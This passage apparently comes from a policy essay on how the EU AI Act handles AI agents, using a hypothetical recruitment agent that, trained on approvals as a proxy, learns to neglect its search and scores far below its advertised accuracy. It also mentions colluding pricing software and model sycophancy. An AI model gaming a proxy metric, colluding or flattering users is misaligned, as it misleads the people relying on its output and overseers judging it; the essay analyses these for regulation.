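Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. Changes in an agent's objectives, and goals that it pursues in unintended ways, "remain largely out of scope". They point to pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins. This could happen without any component failing. They accept that a court might interpret robustness broadly enough to cover failures that arise when several systems interact.

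They describe Article 9 as a partial corrective because it covers more than performance metrics. But it is limited to risks that design or technical information can reduce, so it may leave out unanticipated harm that emerges in use.

The recruitment example is a fairly easy case for the broad reading here, because the company can reduce the risk by design, for instance by basing the agent's reward on the judgement of assessors who read full applications. An authority with the assessor's figure of 53% and the company's advertising would have a good case under Articles 9 and 10. It could also argue that the 90% figure never measured the agent's accuracy at the task the company sold it for.

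The case gets weaker if the company describes the agent everywhere as a tool that prepares shortlists for approval. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider could not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category merely by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service if its other materials suggest otherwise. But those guidelines concern which systems are high-risk, so they don't stop a provider from choosing a modest purpose that its product is sure to fulfil.

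The narrow reading also understates the scope of product-safety law, which has always covered more than departures from a specification. A toy with parts small enough to choke a child is unsafe even if it matches its drawings. Toy makers know to look for small parts because the hazard is familiar and easy to measure, but the makers of recruitment agents don't yet have a comparable list of known hazards.

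The broad reading seems to better describe what an authority could do once it knew the facts, at least when the advertising is as bold as in the example. The narrow reading better describes what is likely to happen before then, because the company assesses itself, chooses its own metric and has no explicit duty to compare approvals with suitability. The authority may therefore never see the 53%.

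JTC 21 could close much of this gap without any change to the law. The risk management standard could require every provider that trains a system on a substitute for its real aim to check the result against a measure it did not use in training. For recruitment, the assessor's reading of 200 applications would be enough. The check would be harder for housing assistance because the assessors would disagree, but a provider could still report how often they did.

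### What the model's maker has to pass on

The language model that the recruitment company bought was probably not neutral. It may already have tended to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. If so, the model's maker may have measured this tendency and described it in the Model Report that it sends to the AI Office under the Code, but the recruitment company has no right to see that report.

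Article 53 only requires makers of general-purpose models to give the providers who build on them enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its licence and information about the training data. It does not mention the model's propensities or the results of safety tests.

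A strong tendency to flatter or cheat is surely a limitation for a company building a recruitment tool, so the duty should cover it. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the duty is vague in practice. A model's maker could report good performance on many tasks and add only general caveats, and the company would have few ways under the Act to demand more. The maker can also refuse to disclose trade secrets.

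The 2026 amendments created a stronger duty that would apply if the company had turned a finished general-purpose assistant into a recruitment agent. Under the amended Article 25(2), as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the assistant's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company access for testing. The provider could avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the assistant for high-risk uses.

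It is odd that a company is entitled to hear about failure modes when it adapts a finished assistant, but only to a "good understanding" when it builds on the model inside. Article 25 requires a written agreement between a high-risk provider and its suppliers, which could provide for the missing information. A small company could ask for the sycophancy results there, but it has little bargaining power against a supplier with thousands of customers.

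Public tests can partly fill the gap. For example, Gray Swan's public tracker includes a sycophancy test, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. If the AI Office required model makers to pass on the descriptions of propensities already in their Model Reports, small companies would not have to depend on a startup's choice of tests.

Information also has to travel the other way. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's maker cannot fully foresee the risks that arise once another company connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. In the example, even a complete list of the model's propensities would describe it as it was before the recruitment company trained it on approvals. That training taught the agent to neglect its search, so only the recruitment company could have tested for this before the agent went on sale.
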